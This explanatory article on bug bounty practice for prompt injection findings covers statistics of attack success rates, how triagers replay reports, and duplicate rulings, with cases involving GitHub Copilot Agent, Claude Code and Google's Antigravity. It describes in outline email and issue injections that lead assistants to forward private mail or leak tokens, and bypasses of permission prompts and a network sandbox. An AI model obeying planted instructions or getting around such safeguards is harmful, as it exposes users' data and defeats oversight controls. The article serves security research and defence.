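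Between trials, the researcher deletes the copy that the assistant forwarded, restores the ten messages, and opens a new conversation. If memory stays on, the assistant might save a note in the first trial that the user forwards mail to this address, which would make every later trial easier. Later trials can also become harder if the product flags the account after several suspicious requests.

For every trial, the researcher should record the result, the date and time with the time zone, the displayed product and model version, the type of account, the tools and permissions in use, and any setting that differs from the default. The times can reveal a change on the company's side. Suppose the attack works in 11 of the first 25 trials and 1 of the last 25. If the success rate had stayed constant, 12 successes in 50 trials would split at least this unevenly only about once in 500 such experiments.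 The researcher should then report the two halves separately and suspect an update or a flagged account.

It also helps to run trials that use the same email without the hidden instructions. If the assistant never forwards the private message in those trials, the triager has less reason to think an ordinary mistake caused the forwarding.

Failures belong in the report along with the successes. Suppose a researcher runs five sets of ten trials on an attack whose true rate is 24%, and submits only the best set. There is about a 29% chance that at least one set will show five or more successes, so the researcher could easily report that the attack works half the time. A researcher who instead stops at the first success, and divides one by the number of trials, will on average report 45% for the same attack. Adding a few more trials whenever the result falls short of a target also inflates the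 rate, though less, which is why the plan fixes the number of trials in advance.

Rewording the attack between trials causes a different problem, because each wording has its own success rate. In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against AI systems that act for a user. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much the wording can matter. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. A researcher who ran 25 trials of each and combined the results would get a success rate of about 46%, far from the actual rate of either attack.

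CAISI's testers developed their attacks on one random group of tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back. A bounty researcher can do much the same by trying different wordings at first, then settling on one and counting only new trials with it. The earlier attempts are still worth mentioning in the report ("I tried 14 wordings before this one") because they indicate how much work an attacker would need. They do not make the final rate less valid, since a real attacker would also use the best wording available.

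### From a count to a range

Suppose the researcher follows the plan and the private message arrives in 12 of the 50 trials. The estimated success rate is

p̂ = k / n

where k is the number of successes, n is the number of trials, and p̂ (read "p-hat") is the estimate. Here p̂ = 12 / 50 = 0.24, or 24%.

Another 50 trials would probably give a slightly different count, so the estimate needs a range. The Wilson 95% interval works well even for small numbers of trials. It has a center and a margin on either side:

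center = (p̂ + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

margin = z × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n + z² / 4n² ) / (1 + z² / n)

Here p̂ and n mean the same as before, and z sets the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). In the example, the center is 0.259 and the margin is 0.116, so the interval runs from 14.3% to 37.4%. If many researchers measured many attacks this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The interval here includes the three-in-ten rate from the earlier example, so a result of 12 out of 50 is compatible with that rate.

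The center is a little above 24% because the formula pulls every estimate toward 50%, most strongly when there are few trials. This prevents absurd results when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 10 successes in 10 trials, a simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a margin around p̂, gives a range from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval starts at 72%.

More trials narrow the interval slowly, and halving its width takes about four times as many. If the researcher ran 200 trials and got 48 successes, still 24%, the interval would run from about 19% to 30%. The interval covers only chance variation between trials under the same conditions, so it doesn't reflect the effect of a triager having a different type of account or the company adding a filter the following week.

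The interval is most useful when a program sets a minimum rate, such as the 50% that OpenAI requires for some findings. If one researcher reports 7 successes in 10 trials and another reports 21 in 30, both have a rate of 70%.

| Result | Estimated rate | Wilson 95% interval | Establishes at least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% | No |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% | Yes |
| 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% | No, and it points clearly to a rate below 50% |

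The first researcher may well have an attack that works more than half the time, but ten trials are too few to establish it. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would produce 7 or more successes in 10 trials about 17% of the time, but 21 or more in 30 trials only about 2% of the time.

A researcher whose attack has a success rate not far above 50% needs more trials than these examples suggest. With 30 trials, at least 21 must succeed for the whole confidence interval to be above 50%. An attack that works 60% of the time would succeed that often in only about 18% of such tests. A program that required this result from 30 trials would turn away most reports of such attacks, even though they meet its rule, so it should either accept larger tests or treat a result like 18 of 30 as inconclusive.

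### When someone can try again

A 24% success rate may sound like an unreliable attack, but the attacker can often send another email. If each attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and n is now the number of attempts someone makes, not the number of trials in the measurement. The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them fail, and subtracting from 1 leaves the chance that at least one works.

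If each email has a 24% chance of working, an attacker who sends five has a 75% chance of at least one success, and one who sends ten has a 94% chance. The researcher knows the 24% rate only roughly, so the chance for five emails should be reported as a range, from 54% to 90%, based on the two ends of the Wilson interval. The same formula gives the chance that a triager who replays the attack several times will see it work.

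The formula fails when attempts are not independent or do not share one success rate. For example, an attack might work every time on 24% of accounts, perhaps those with a certain setting, and never on the rest. Ten attempts against a random victim would then have the same 24% chance of success as one, because repeating the attack does not help if the account is immune. A researcher who tests on one account cannot distinguish this from ordinary chance, but trials on a second account with different settings would help.

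Larger published tests also show that repeated attempts raise the success rate. CAISI took five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and made 25 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and the VentureBeat figures for Opus 4.6 go up to 200 attempts. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

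| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 and far too high in every other case. The most likely reason is that each single-attempt figure is an average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose four tasks each succeed 71% of the time and a fifth never does, so the average is 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four have almost certainly each succeeded at least once, which raises the average to 80%. These numbers are invented, and CAISI's actual tasks varied less neatly, but the example reproduces both of CAISI's averages.

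A researcher should therefore apply the formula to one attack in one setting, and preferably only to small numbers of attempts. "About 75% within five emails" is a reasonable inference from 12 successes in 50 trials, but "practically certain within 50 emails" assumes that the product will respond the same way through 50 attacks. Filters may start blocking the emails, or the victim may notice them.

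An attacker with many victims can estimate how many attacks will succeed by multiplying the number of victims by the success rate. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that reaches a thousand inboxes and "compromises every agent that summarizes it". If the attack instead had a 24% success rate in tests, and the test conditions resembled the victims' accounts, about 240 of the thousand agents would forward the mail. The expected number is the same whether the attack has a 24% chance of working on each account or always works on 24% of them.

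### How developers report their own rates

AI developers also expect prompt injection to work only some of the time. Anthropic defines a model's robustness by how often an attacker can get it to follow an injected instruction, and tests this in coding, tool use, graphical computer use and web browsing. One of its tests is a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios, drawn from public competitions in which people attacked leading models. The scenarios involve serious harm such as stolen data and unwanted payments. As of September 2026, Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model on that benchmark.

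Recent rates are much lower than CAISI's early ones, though the tests are not directly comparable. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attack tool succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios.

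If each of the 129 scenarios counted as one trial, zero successes would still give a Wilson interval from 0% to about 2.9%. The scenarios are also only a sample of possible attacks. In CAISI's tests, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% with new attacks on a model that had resisted the old ones well.

These published rates are evidence against treating a single failed attempt as proof that a report is false. A developer that considers a 2% success rate worth measuring and reducing has already accepted that a real weakness can fail to appear in most trials. The company still doesn't have to pay for every 2% finding. A rate that is useful for comparing models in a benchmark may not justify a bounty for a particular flaw, and a program can reasonably decide that a rare effect with little harm is not worth an engineer's time.

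A low average success rate across a benchmark does not disprove a report about one attack, because the average can include a few scenarios with high rates. Attacks on a model could succeed 2% of the time on average, while one particular email succeeds in 12 of 50 trials (24%). To dispute the 24%, the company would have to run that email under the recorded conditions and count how often it succeeds.

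## When the triager cannot reproduce the finding

A triager may fail to reproduce a finding even when the report reaches the right program, names a victim and states a measured success rate. Bugcrowd then marks the report Not Reproducible. Intigriti closes it as Not Applicable, which lowers the researcher's validity ratio, a score the platform keeps for each researcher. Whether a few failed attempts justify either decision depends on how often the attack works.

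### What a replay involves

Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023) makes replication the triager's third step, after checking scope and duplicates. For some reports, setting up the test takes longer than carrying out the attack. In *The View from the Other Side*, Pohekar, writing about working as an analyst at HackerOne, tells researchers that a triager may be visiting an application for the first time just to check their report.

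To reproduce the email assistant finding, for example, the triager needs a victim account with the same subscription, tools and permissions as the researcher's, and a second mailbox to act as the outside address. The product should be on the version the researcher recorded, if the company still offers it. Each replay follows the researcher's plan, including the five-minute wait for the message and the reset afterwards. A replay takes about six minutes, so ten take about an hour.

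### How often a real finding is missed

If the attack has success rate p, the chance that m replays all fail is (1 − p)^m. The last column below shows the smallest number of replays that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. This number is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Success rate | 1 replay fails | 3 all fail | 5 all fail | 10 all fail | Replays for a 95% chance of a success |
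|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 149 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 24% | 76% | 44% | 25% | 6% | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

A triager who tries the email attack three times will miss it 44% of the time. Even 11 replays may be too few. If the attack's true success rate is 14.3%, the lower end of the Wilson interval, all 11 would fail about 18% of the time. To be fair to the researcher, a triager should plan for the lower end, which means 20 replays.

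The triager can also work out which success rates a run of failures rules out. By the rule of three, if n attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The upper limit is about 10% after 30 failures and about 3% after 100. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the success rate p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is roughly 3/n.

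With only a few replays, the shortcut sets the upper limit too high. For five failures it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%. Five failures are therefore still compatible with an attack that works four times in ten. The shortcut also gives a slightly lower limit than the Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions. For the 129 browser scenarios in which every attack on Opus 5 failed, the shortcut gives 2.3% and the Wilson interval gives 2.9%.

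A closing comment that reads "unable to reproduce" omits the number of attempts and the type of account used. From "No success in 10 replays on a free account", the researcher could infer that the success rate on that account is probably below 26%, which doesn't contradict a measured rate of 24%. The researcher would also learn that the triager used a free account, which may be why the finding didn't reproduce.

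### Why triagers cannot keep trying

Triagers are right to object to unlimited retries, which would take a lot of time. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* puts a senior engineer's time on a typical report at 30 to 60 minutes. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, so a full human review of each would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Replaying the email attack 29 times would add almost three hours to the review of a single report.

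Elastic has automated much of its triage. Its system rejects about 70% of reports before trying to reproduce them, and the machines that replay the rest shut down after 30 minutes. Elastic designed the system for flaws in its own search and monitoring software, where 30 minutes may well be enough. If another program applied the same limit to the email assistant, it would have time for only five replays and would miss an attack that succeeds 10% of the time more often than not.

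Some reports are also invented. *From Reviewers' Lens* warned that AI-written reports can contain fabricated evidence, and *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that good writing used to be a sign of careful work. Now triagers must check whether a well-organized report describes anything real. Software that only reads the report does not solve this. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort public HackerOne reports into valid and invalid, it labeled about 72% of the invalid ones valid.

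How much a failed replay should count depends on how believable the report was to begin with. Let a be the chance that the report is true before any replay, and let m now be the chance that all the replays would fail if it is true. If a false report never reproduces, the chance that the report is true after those failures is

a × m / (a × m + 1 − a)

*HackerOne launches h1 Validation to tackle AI flaws* (Knowles, 2026) reported that HackerOne confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable. That figure covers all kinds of software, but it is a usable starting estimate for a report with no particular evidence in its favor. Five replays of a real attack that works 24% of the time would all fail about 25% of the time, so five failures lower the chance that the report is true from 25% to about 8%, and closing it is understandable. Good evidence can save the triager many replays. If it had already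 raised the chance to 80%, the same five failures would leave it at 50%, and closing the report would be wrong about half the time.

For the email attack, a workable plan is to allow 20 replays and stop at the first success that meets the report's own definition. If the first five fail, the triager should describe the test setup to the researcher and ask what differs before running the other 15, which would take another hour and a half. If the report gives no success rate or number of trials, the triager can fairly stop at five and ask for them. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 51 maintainers, and the new platform feature they most often wanted was a mandatory working demonstration of the flaw.

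A program can also automate the reruns. In kernelCTF, a Google bounty for attacks on the core of the Linux operating system, an automated job reruns each submitted attack and reports how often it succeeds. Under rules from about 2023, Google paid an extra $10,000 for attacks that worked in at least 90% of runs. On one test system with a deliberately random memory defense, it accepted only attacks that worked in at least 70%. A company could similarly rerun an email attack overnight, but a 70% minimum would exclude many attacks that work often enough to hurt people.

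### Four causes of a failed replay

Even in ordinary software, a reported bug may not reproduce for several reasons. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) examined 576 bug reports that developers could not reproduce and identified 11 factors, including intermittent bugs, missing information and bugs that were never real. For an AI finding, the triager mainly has to consider chance, a different environment, a change to the product since the report, and a false claim.

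The triager's failures may be bad luck, which the triager can check by comparing the two sets of trials. The researcher had 12 successes in 50 trials, and the triager has had none in 11. If both faced the same success rate, all 12 successes would fall among the researcher's trials about 7% of the time, so bad luck is still plausible. After 20 failed replays, that probability drops to about 1%, and the triager should look for another explanation.

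A triager may fail to reproduce a finding because their environment differs from the reporter's. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) tested published demonstrations of 150 known flaws in conventional software. The testers could not reproduce 32 of them even after extra work. In 22 cases they could not set up the right environment, in eight the report lacked necessary information, and two remained unexplained. Sometimes the vulnerable version was no longer available. This problem is likely to be worse for AI products because the company runs them on its own servers and can withdraw a version at any time.

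To check whether account differences are the cause, the triager can log in to the researcher's test account and run the attack there. If it works there but not in the triager's own account, a difference between the accounts is responsible. The triager can find it by changing one setting at a time, starting with memory, permissions and subscription level.

A finding may stop reproducing because the vendor has silently fixed the flaw or changed the model. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarize a file without recording the access in the customer's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Microsoft changed the report's status to "reproducing" on July 7. When Korman went to add evidence three days later, the product already behaved differently. Korman feared that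 Microsoft would claim it could not reproduce the flaw, and asked what was going on. Microsoft changed the status to "develop", its label for work on a fix, without explaining. It later rated the flaw "important" and gave August 17 as the date of the full fix.

Korman noticed the change only by going back to the product, which any researcher can do. If the researcher reruns the email attack 20 times in the original account and it never works, the failures are unlikely to be chance, for the same reason as in the triager's case. The program can then look for changes to the model, the filters or the developer's instructions between the last success and the first failed replay. A triager at a platform has to ask the program to do this. Pohekar writes that when a program is unaware of a change, analysts can do nothing and the report is closed as Informative, so researchers should keep proof from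 before the change.

A run of failures does not prove that the company fixed anything. Rehberger's data theft from Claude stopped working for a time, then worked again after he reworked the instructions.

The claim may be false, sometimes through an honest mistake, such as believing an assistant that merely said it had forwarded the mail. The triager can test the claim by putting a secret random phrase in a private message in the victim account. The researcher sends the attack email, the triager asks the assistant for a summary, and they repeat this up to the agreed number of attempts. If the researcher can then state the phrase, the private message leaked. If not, the claim may still be true, but the researcher has had a fair chance to prove it. This test works only for attacks that steal data. For an attack that changes a setting, the triager can check the setting in an account the researcher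 cannot access.

### Evidence that survives a failed replay

When the replays fail, the triager still has whatever the researcher recorded while the attack worked. The table ranks that evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How someone could fake or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side log | What the assistant received and which tools it used | The researcher cannot edit it, but could have prepared the account in an earlier conversation |
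| Recorded effect in an outside system | Data left the account and arrived somewhere else | The researcher could have sent the data by hand |
| Code or configuration | A control is missing, or the developers meant to prevent the effect | The code may be outdated or unused, or another control may block the attack |
| Full transcript | The order of requests, answers and tool calls | Anyone can edit text, and a model can describe actions it never took |
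| Video | The steps, and one apparent success | The researcher could edit it, prepare something off screen, or show one success out of many attempts |

The log comes first because the company keeps it. To help the triager find it, the researcher should give the exact time and the conversation identifier, a code that many services attach to each chat. The log and an outside record are much stronger evidence together. For example, if the log contains a call to the forwarding tool at 14:02 and the message reached the outside mailbox seconds later, the researcher could not easily have faked the match.

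A missing log entry proves much less. Korman's finding was a gap in a log, and Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes an intermittent one in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In September 2025, Datadog reported that Copilot Studio failed to log several administrative actions, including the removal of an agent's login requirement. Microsoft reproduced the problem within two weeks and repaired it. By November, two of the four repaired event types were missing again in Datadog's tests. Later, Copilot Studio logged them occasionally or not at all, even though the testers followed the same procedure.

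Datadog sent more test data in December and January. On March 2, 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not replicate the behavior. Each side may have described its own tests accurately, since an intermittent fault can appear for one team and not another. Both this case and Korman's involve logs that customers see, and a company's internal records may be more complete. Even so, an engineer who finds no trace of a conversation should check for delays and gaps in the logs before deciding that the researcher made it up. Datadog waited 24 hours for late entries before it counted an event as missing.

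Researchers should save transcripts immediately. Korman had seen Copilot skip the log by accident but could no longer show it, because Copilot had shortened the old chat. A link to a conversation on the company's own site is better evidence than pasted text, which anyone can alter.

Video ranks last as proof, but it can prevent a failed replay. Pohekar prefers it for reports with a long setup, because the triager can see every step. The steps should still be in writing, because software now does the first review of many reports. When Zheng and colleagues tested language models as reviewers, reports that consisted mainly of screenshots or video gave the models too little text to judge.

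### GitHub's Copilot Agent

Evidence of this kind led GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, to reopen a report from the security engineer Aonan Guan. GitHub's Copilot Agent is an AI system that takes a written task, called an issue, and proposes changes to the code. Guan found that an outsider could hide instructions in an issue. If a developer assigned that issue to the agent, the agent disclosed access tokens, which work much like passwords. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account, dated April 15, 2026.

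GitHub closed the report as Informative. According to Guan, it called the finding "a known issue" and said staff "were unable to reproduce" it. Elsewhere he quotes GitHub as saying that the issue "does not present a significant security risk". GitHub's staff may have known about the general weakness but failed to trigger this example of it, which would explain why they described an issue they could not reproduce as known. They may also have been unlucky, but Guan gives neither a success rate nor the number of times GitHub tried, so we can't tell how likely that is.

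Guan examined the code that GitHub ships with the agent and found a function that removes sensitive values before the agent runs a command, and a list of what to remove. Someone at GitHub had evidently meant to keep those credentials out of the agent's reach. Companies rarely build a filter against something they consider harmless, so this was a strong answer to the claim that the exposure carried no significant risk.

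Guan's evidence that the attack had succeeded was a proposed code change in which the agent had put four credentials, where the attacker could read them. The code could not have shown that the attack succeeded. The proposed change was on GitHub's own site, so GitHub could in principle have checked who created it and when without replaying the attack.

GitHub reopened the report after Guan sent the code evidence. The timing suggests that the code persuaded the staff, although his reply may also have prompted them to test again. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that GitHub paid $500 in March. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub, Anthropic and Google confirmed Guan's findings about their products.

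Anthropic had handled Guan's report differently. According to The Next Web, it asked whether the technique could steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens, and raised the severity score slightly after confirming that it could. Anthropic paid only $100, but its question gave Guan a chance to provide the missing information before it ruled.

In its final answer, GitHub no longer mentioned trouble reproducing the finding. Guan had persuaded the company to take it seriously, but GitHub still maintained that it had known about the weakness before his report, calling the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and a known consequence of the agent's current design. It said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

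## Duplicate rulings when many reports share one weakness

GitHub paid Guan even though it said it already knew about the weakness. Salesforce, by contrast, pays no bounty for a flaw that another researcher or its own staff found earlier.

### The ordinary rule and what it costs

Programs usually pay the first person who sends a reproducible report, and pay once per root cause, the underlying defect to which the program attributes a report. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic rewards only the first report it receives, "provided that it can be fully reproduced", and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities that come from one underlying issue. These rules save a program from paying twice for the same information and stop researchers from splitting one flaw into many reports. They also give researchers a reason to report quickly.

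Much of researchers' work goes unpaid as a result. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30% to 40% of bounty submissions and notes that people may spend weeks on a flaw even though only the first report earns money. O'Hare and Shepherd's *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) points out that the race to be first also produces reports that lack detail. While the program is asking for the missing details, someone else may send a fuller report, which then counts as the duplicate. One maintainer whom Ayala and colleagues interviewed had received duplicates of uneven quality and thought the rule was unfair to whoever wrote the better report.

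Duplicates are still useful to a program. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) treats a duplicate from a different researcher as an independent rediscovery. If two outsiders found the same flaw separately, an attacker could probably find it too, so the program has a reason to fix it sooner.

Requiring reports of AI findings to reproduce makes duplicate rulings depend partly on luck. Suppose two researchers report the same email attack, which works 24% of the time, and the triager replays each report five times. There is about a 19% chance that the earlier report fails every replay and the later one succeeds at least once (0.25 × 0.75), in which case the slower researcher would collect the bounty. A triager who confirms the later report should retest the earlier one before anyone gets paid.

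### What "root cause" can mean for prompt injection

Anderson's guide for programs on Intigriti, *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, applies the same one-fix test as HackerOne, under which two reports are duplicates if the fix for the first would also have fixed the second. If two parts of a website each need their own fix, the reports are not duplicates. Even in ordinary software, reports and bugs do not match one to one. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), reviewers at Google may turn one report into several bugs for different product teams, though most reports produce none.

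With prompt injection, a program could reasonably attribute a report to any of these causes:

- the wording of the attack
- the entry point, such as an email or a calendar invitation
- the action the assistant takes, such as forwarding mail
- the missing control that would have stopped the action, such as a request for the user's approval
- the model's inability to separate instructions from data

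If a program treats the model's inability to resist prompt injection as the root cause, every prompt injection report after the first is a duplicate. The first ticket might stay open for years, since The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI expects the problem to take years of work and calls firm guarantees "challenging". A program that ruled this way would never pay for another prompt injection report, and researchers would soon stop reporting new routes to its users' data.

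Paying for each new wording has the opposite problem, because people can reword an injection as easily as a jailbreak. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that after a vendor blocks one prompt, another turns up, often the same day.

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025), bounty researcher Joseph Thacker argues for judging duplicates by the missing control. Thacker describes three bugs in an application that lets users chat with their email. In each, a malicious email makes the assistant leak a summary of the inbox. The first leaks it through an image that the application loads automatically, the second through an email the assistant sends, and the third through a web request. All three have the same entry point and the same harm, but the fixes differ. The application could restrict where images load from, require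 approval for outgoing mail, or stop the assistant from opening arbitrary addresses, and each fix would close only one of the leaks.

Thacker estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real flaw is what the product lets the model do. That figure is an impression, but the argument does not depend on it. One exception he gives is an assistant that reads security logs and decides which threats to report. If an attacker plants text in the logs that makes the assistant ignore a real threat, the only complete safeguard would be to have a person review everything, which defeats the assistant's purpose. In such a product the injection itself is the flaw, and it is much harder to argue that two reports of it deserve two bounties.

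### Five reports on one mail assistant

Suppose five researchers report attacks on the email assistant from the earlier examples, which can forward mail and delete files without asking the user. The first four reports arrive before the developers change anything. The developers then add a filter and mark the original report Resolved, but the fifth researcher gets past the filter.

| Report | Entry point | What the assistant does |
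|---|---|---|
| Original | Hidden text in an email | Forwards private mail |
| Rewording | The same, with new wording | Forwards private mail |
| Calendar | Text in a calendar invitation | Forwards private mail |
| Deletion | Hidden text in an email | Deletes files |
| Bypass | The original attack, edited to work again after the fix | Forwards private mail |

The number of bounties depends on what the program counts. In the last column, a bypassed fix also counts as a new finding.

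| The program counts by | Reports it pays for | Bounties | Bounties if a bypass is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | All five | 5 | 5 |
| Entry point plus action | Original, calendar, deletion | 3 | 4 |
| Entry point | Original, calendar | 2 | 3 |
| Missing control | Original | 1 | 2 |

Counting each wording as a separate finding favors anyone with a tool that generates variations. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The team then trained the model to resist each collection and tested it with attacks it had not seen. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection followed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one did so in 11 of 40. The larger collection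 gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups tested. The team attributes this to the tools reusing a trick once it worked, and passing checks for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Forty tasks is a small test, but a program that paid by wording would have paid more for the less useful collection.

If the program treats each combination of entry point and action as a separate finding, it pays researchers who find a new route or a new kind of harm, but not those who only reword an attack. It can still overpay, because an assistant that reads four kinds of content and can take five harmful actions could produce 20 paid findings, even if a single approval step would block them all.

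Counting by entry point alone disadvantages the researcher who reported the deletion, because losing files is a different harm from leaking mail. It suits a company that plans to filter each kind of incoming content separately.

In this example, the program pays least if it counts by missing control, and only the researcher who reports first gains. But this rule doesn't always cost programs the least. Thacker's bugs would earn three bounties under it, but only one if the program counted by entry point.

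The answer under Anderson's test depends on which fix the developers choose, so the test does not settle whether the reports are duplicates. If the developers strip hidden text from incoming email, they also stop the rewording and the deletion, but not the calendar attack. If they require approval before the assistant sends mail, they stop the calendar attack but not the deletion. If they require approval for both sending and deleting, they stop all of the attacks. The triager often has to rule before the developers have chosen a fix, and that choice determines how many people the company owes money.

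Grouping reports by entry point and action is probably the best provisional rule, because a triager can observe both without seeing the code. The program can adjust the payments once it knows the fix. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* lead to a similar result. They recommend full bounties for roughly the first three reports that establish a widespread flaw, then a single bonus for the rest. A later report still earns a full bounty if it requires a substantially different fix. Under these standards, the program would probably pay for the original, the calendar attack, the deletion and the bypass, and give little or nothing for the rewording.

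### How Anthropic, Google and Splunk draw the line

Anthropic's policy also has a notice about Claude Code, its coding tool, which asks for the user's approval before running commands that are not on a permitted list. The company is working on a broader fix for flaws that bypass this prompt. It still welcomes reports of such flaws, but warns that it will probably close a report as a duplicate if the broader fix will cover the flaw.

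The history of the prompt explains the notice. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) reported eight ways to run commands without approval. Anthropic replaced its list of forbidden patterns with a list of allowed ones, and one CVE number (a public identifier for a known flaw) covers all eight. Under Anderson's test, this fix makes the eight bypasses one flaw. Most of them abused different commands, so they would have counted as several flaws if Anthropic had corrected the rule for each command.

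By June 2026 the same researcher had reported about 50 separate flaws that bypassed the permission system (RyotaK, 2026, *Poisoning Claude Code*). Fifty bounties for one weak design would be hard to justify, so Anthropic has a good reason to repair the design and stop paying for each flaw. This arrangement is worse for the researcher, because Anthropic decides that a future repair will cover a report, and nobody outside the company can check that until the repair ships. Meanwhile, the company can use the unpaid reports as test cases. At least it announced the policy in advance, so researchers can choose to work on something else.

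Anthropic appears to treat some missing approvals in Claude Code as separate flaws. CodeAnt AI's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS* describes a way around a different safeguard, the list of applications that the tool may control. The security firm says Anthropic rated this finding High and fixed it.

Google has a broader exclusion. Its 2023 criteria for AI products rule out rewards for "issues that we already know about", and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* repeat the sentence. The exclusion doesn't limit how general Google's knowledge may be or how long an issue may stay unfixed. Google could apply it only to reports of an attack path that already has a ticket, or to all prompt injection.

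At the software company Splunk, the reviewer must prove that a report is a duplicate. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes an AI system that proposes verdicts on reports about Splunk's products. The system may call a report a duplicate only with affirmative proof that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. If the proof is missing or contradictory, the case stays incomplete. Nitu also tracks incorrect duplicate matches. A program could not merge the deletion with the original report under this standard, because deleting files and sending mail are different operations. The calendar attack could still be a duplicate if the reviewer showed that both attacks relied on the same missing approval.

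Splunk's requirement will matter more as companies automate attacks on their own models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trains an automated attacker against its browser agent. A company with thousands of working injections on file will nearly always find one that resembles an outsider's report, but the resemblance is only weak evidence that the two share a cause.

### When the company says it already knew

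Few researchers have published detailed accounts of AI findings that a program ruled duplicates. Thacker writes that the practice has cost him and his friends money, but he doesn't describe any individual ruling. Other cases may be confidential. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, researchers need the program's consent to publish a report if the program has disabled disclosure, even if it closed the report as a duplicate. The published cases therefore can't show how often programs get these rulings wrong.

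Guan, who reported the Copilot finding, has documented the clearest case. On April 3, 2026, he reported a flaw that let traffic past Claude Code's network filter. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company's evidence was that the fix had appeared in a public code repository on March 27 and shipped in version 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan told The Register that he did not dispute the timeline (Lyons, 2026, *Even Claude agrees*). He objected that Anthropic had published no advisory or changelog note.

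The ruling looks correct on those dates, although Guan says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90. The flaw was in ordinary filtering code, so the two sides didn't need to argue about the root cause, and anyone could read the fix. Such evidence is rarely available in prompt injection disputes. The case also shows how silent fixes create duplicates, since Guan might not have filed if a public note had appeared on March 31.

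Google's coding tool Antigravity, released in November 2025, led to a less clear-cut dispute. Google had based it on licensed code from Windsurf, an existing product. Rehberger, who found the Claude data theft, had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found that several still worked in Antigravity. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* says that Google began to list known issues publicly after researchers started reporting them. According to Willison (2025), the list included data theft and code execution through prompt injection, so neither was eligible for a reward, and Google said it was working on fixes. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes another injection reported to Google, which replied that it was expected behavior or a known issue, and out of scope.

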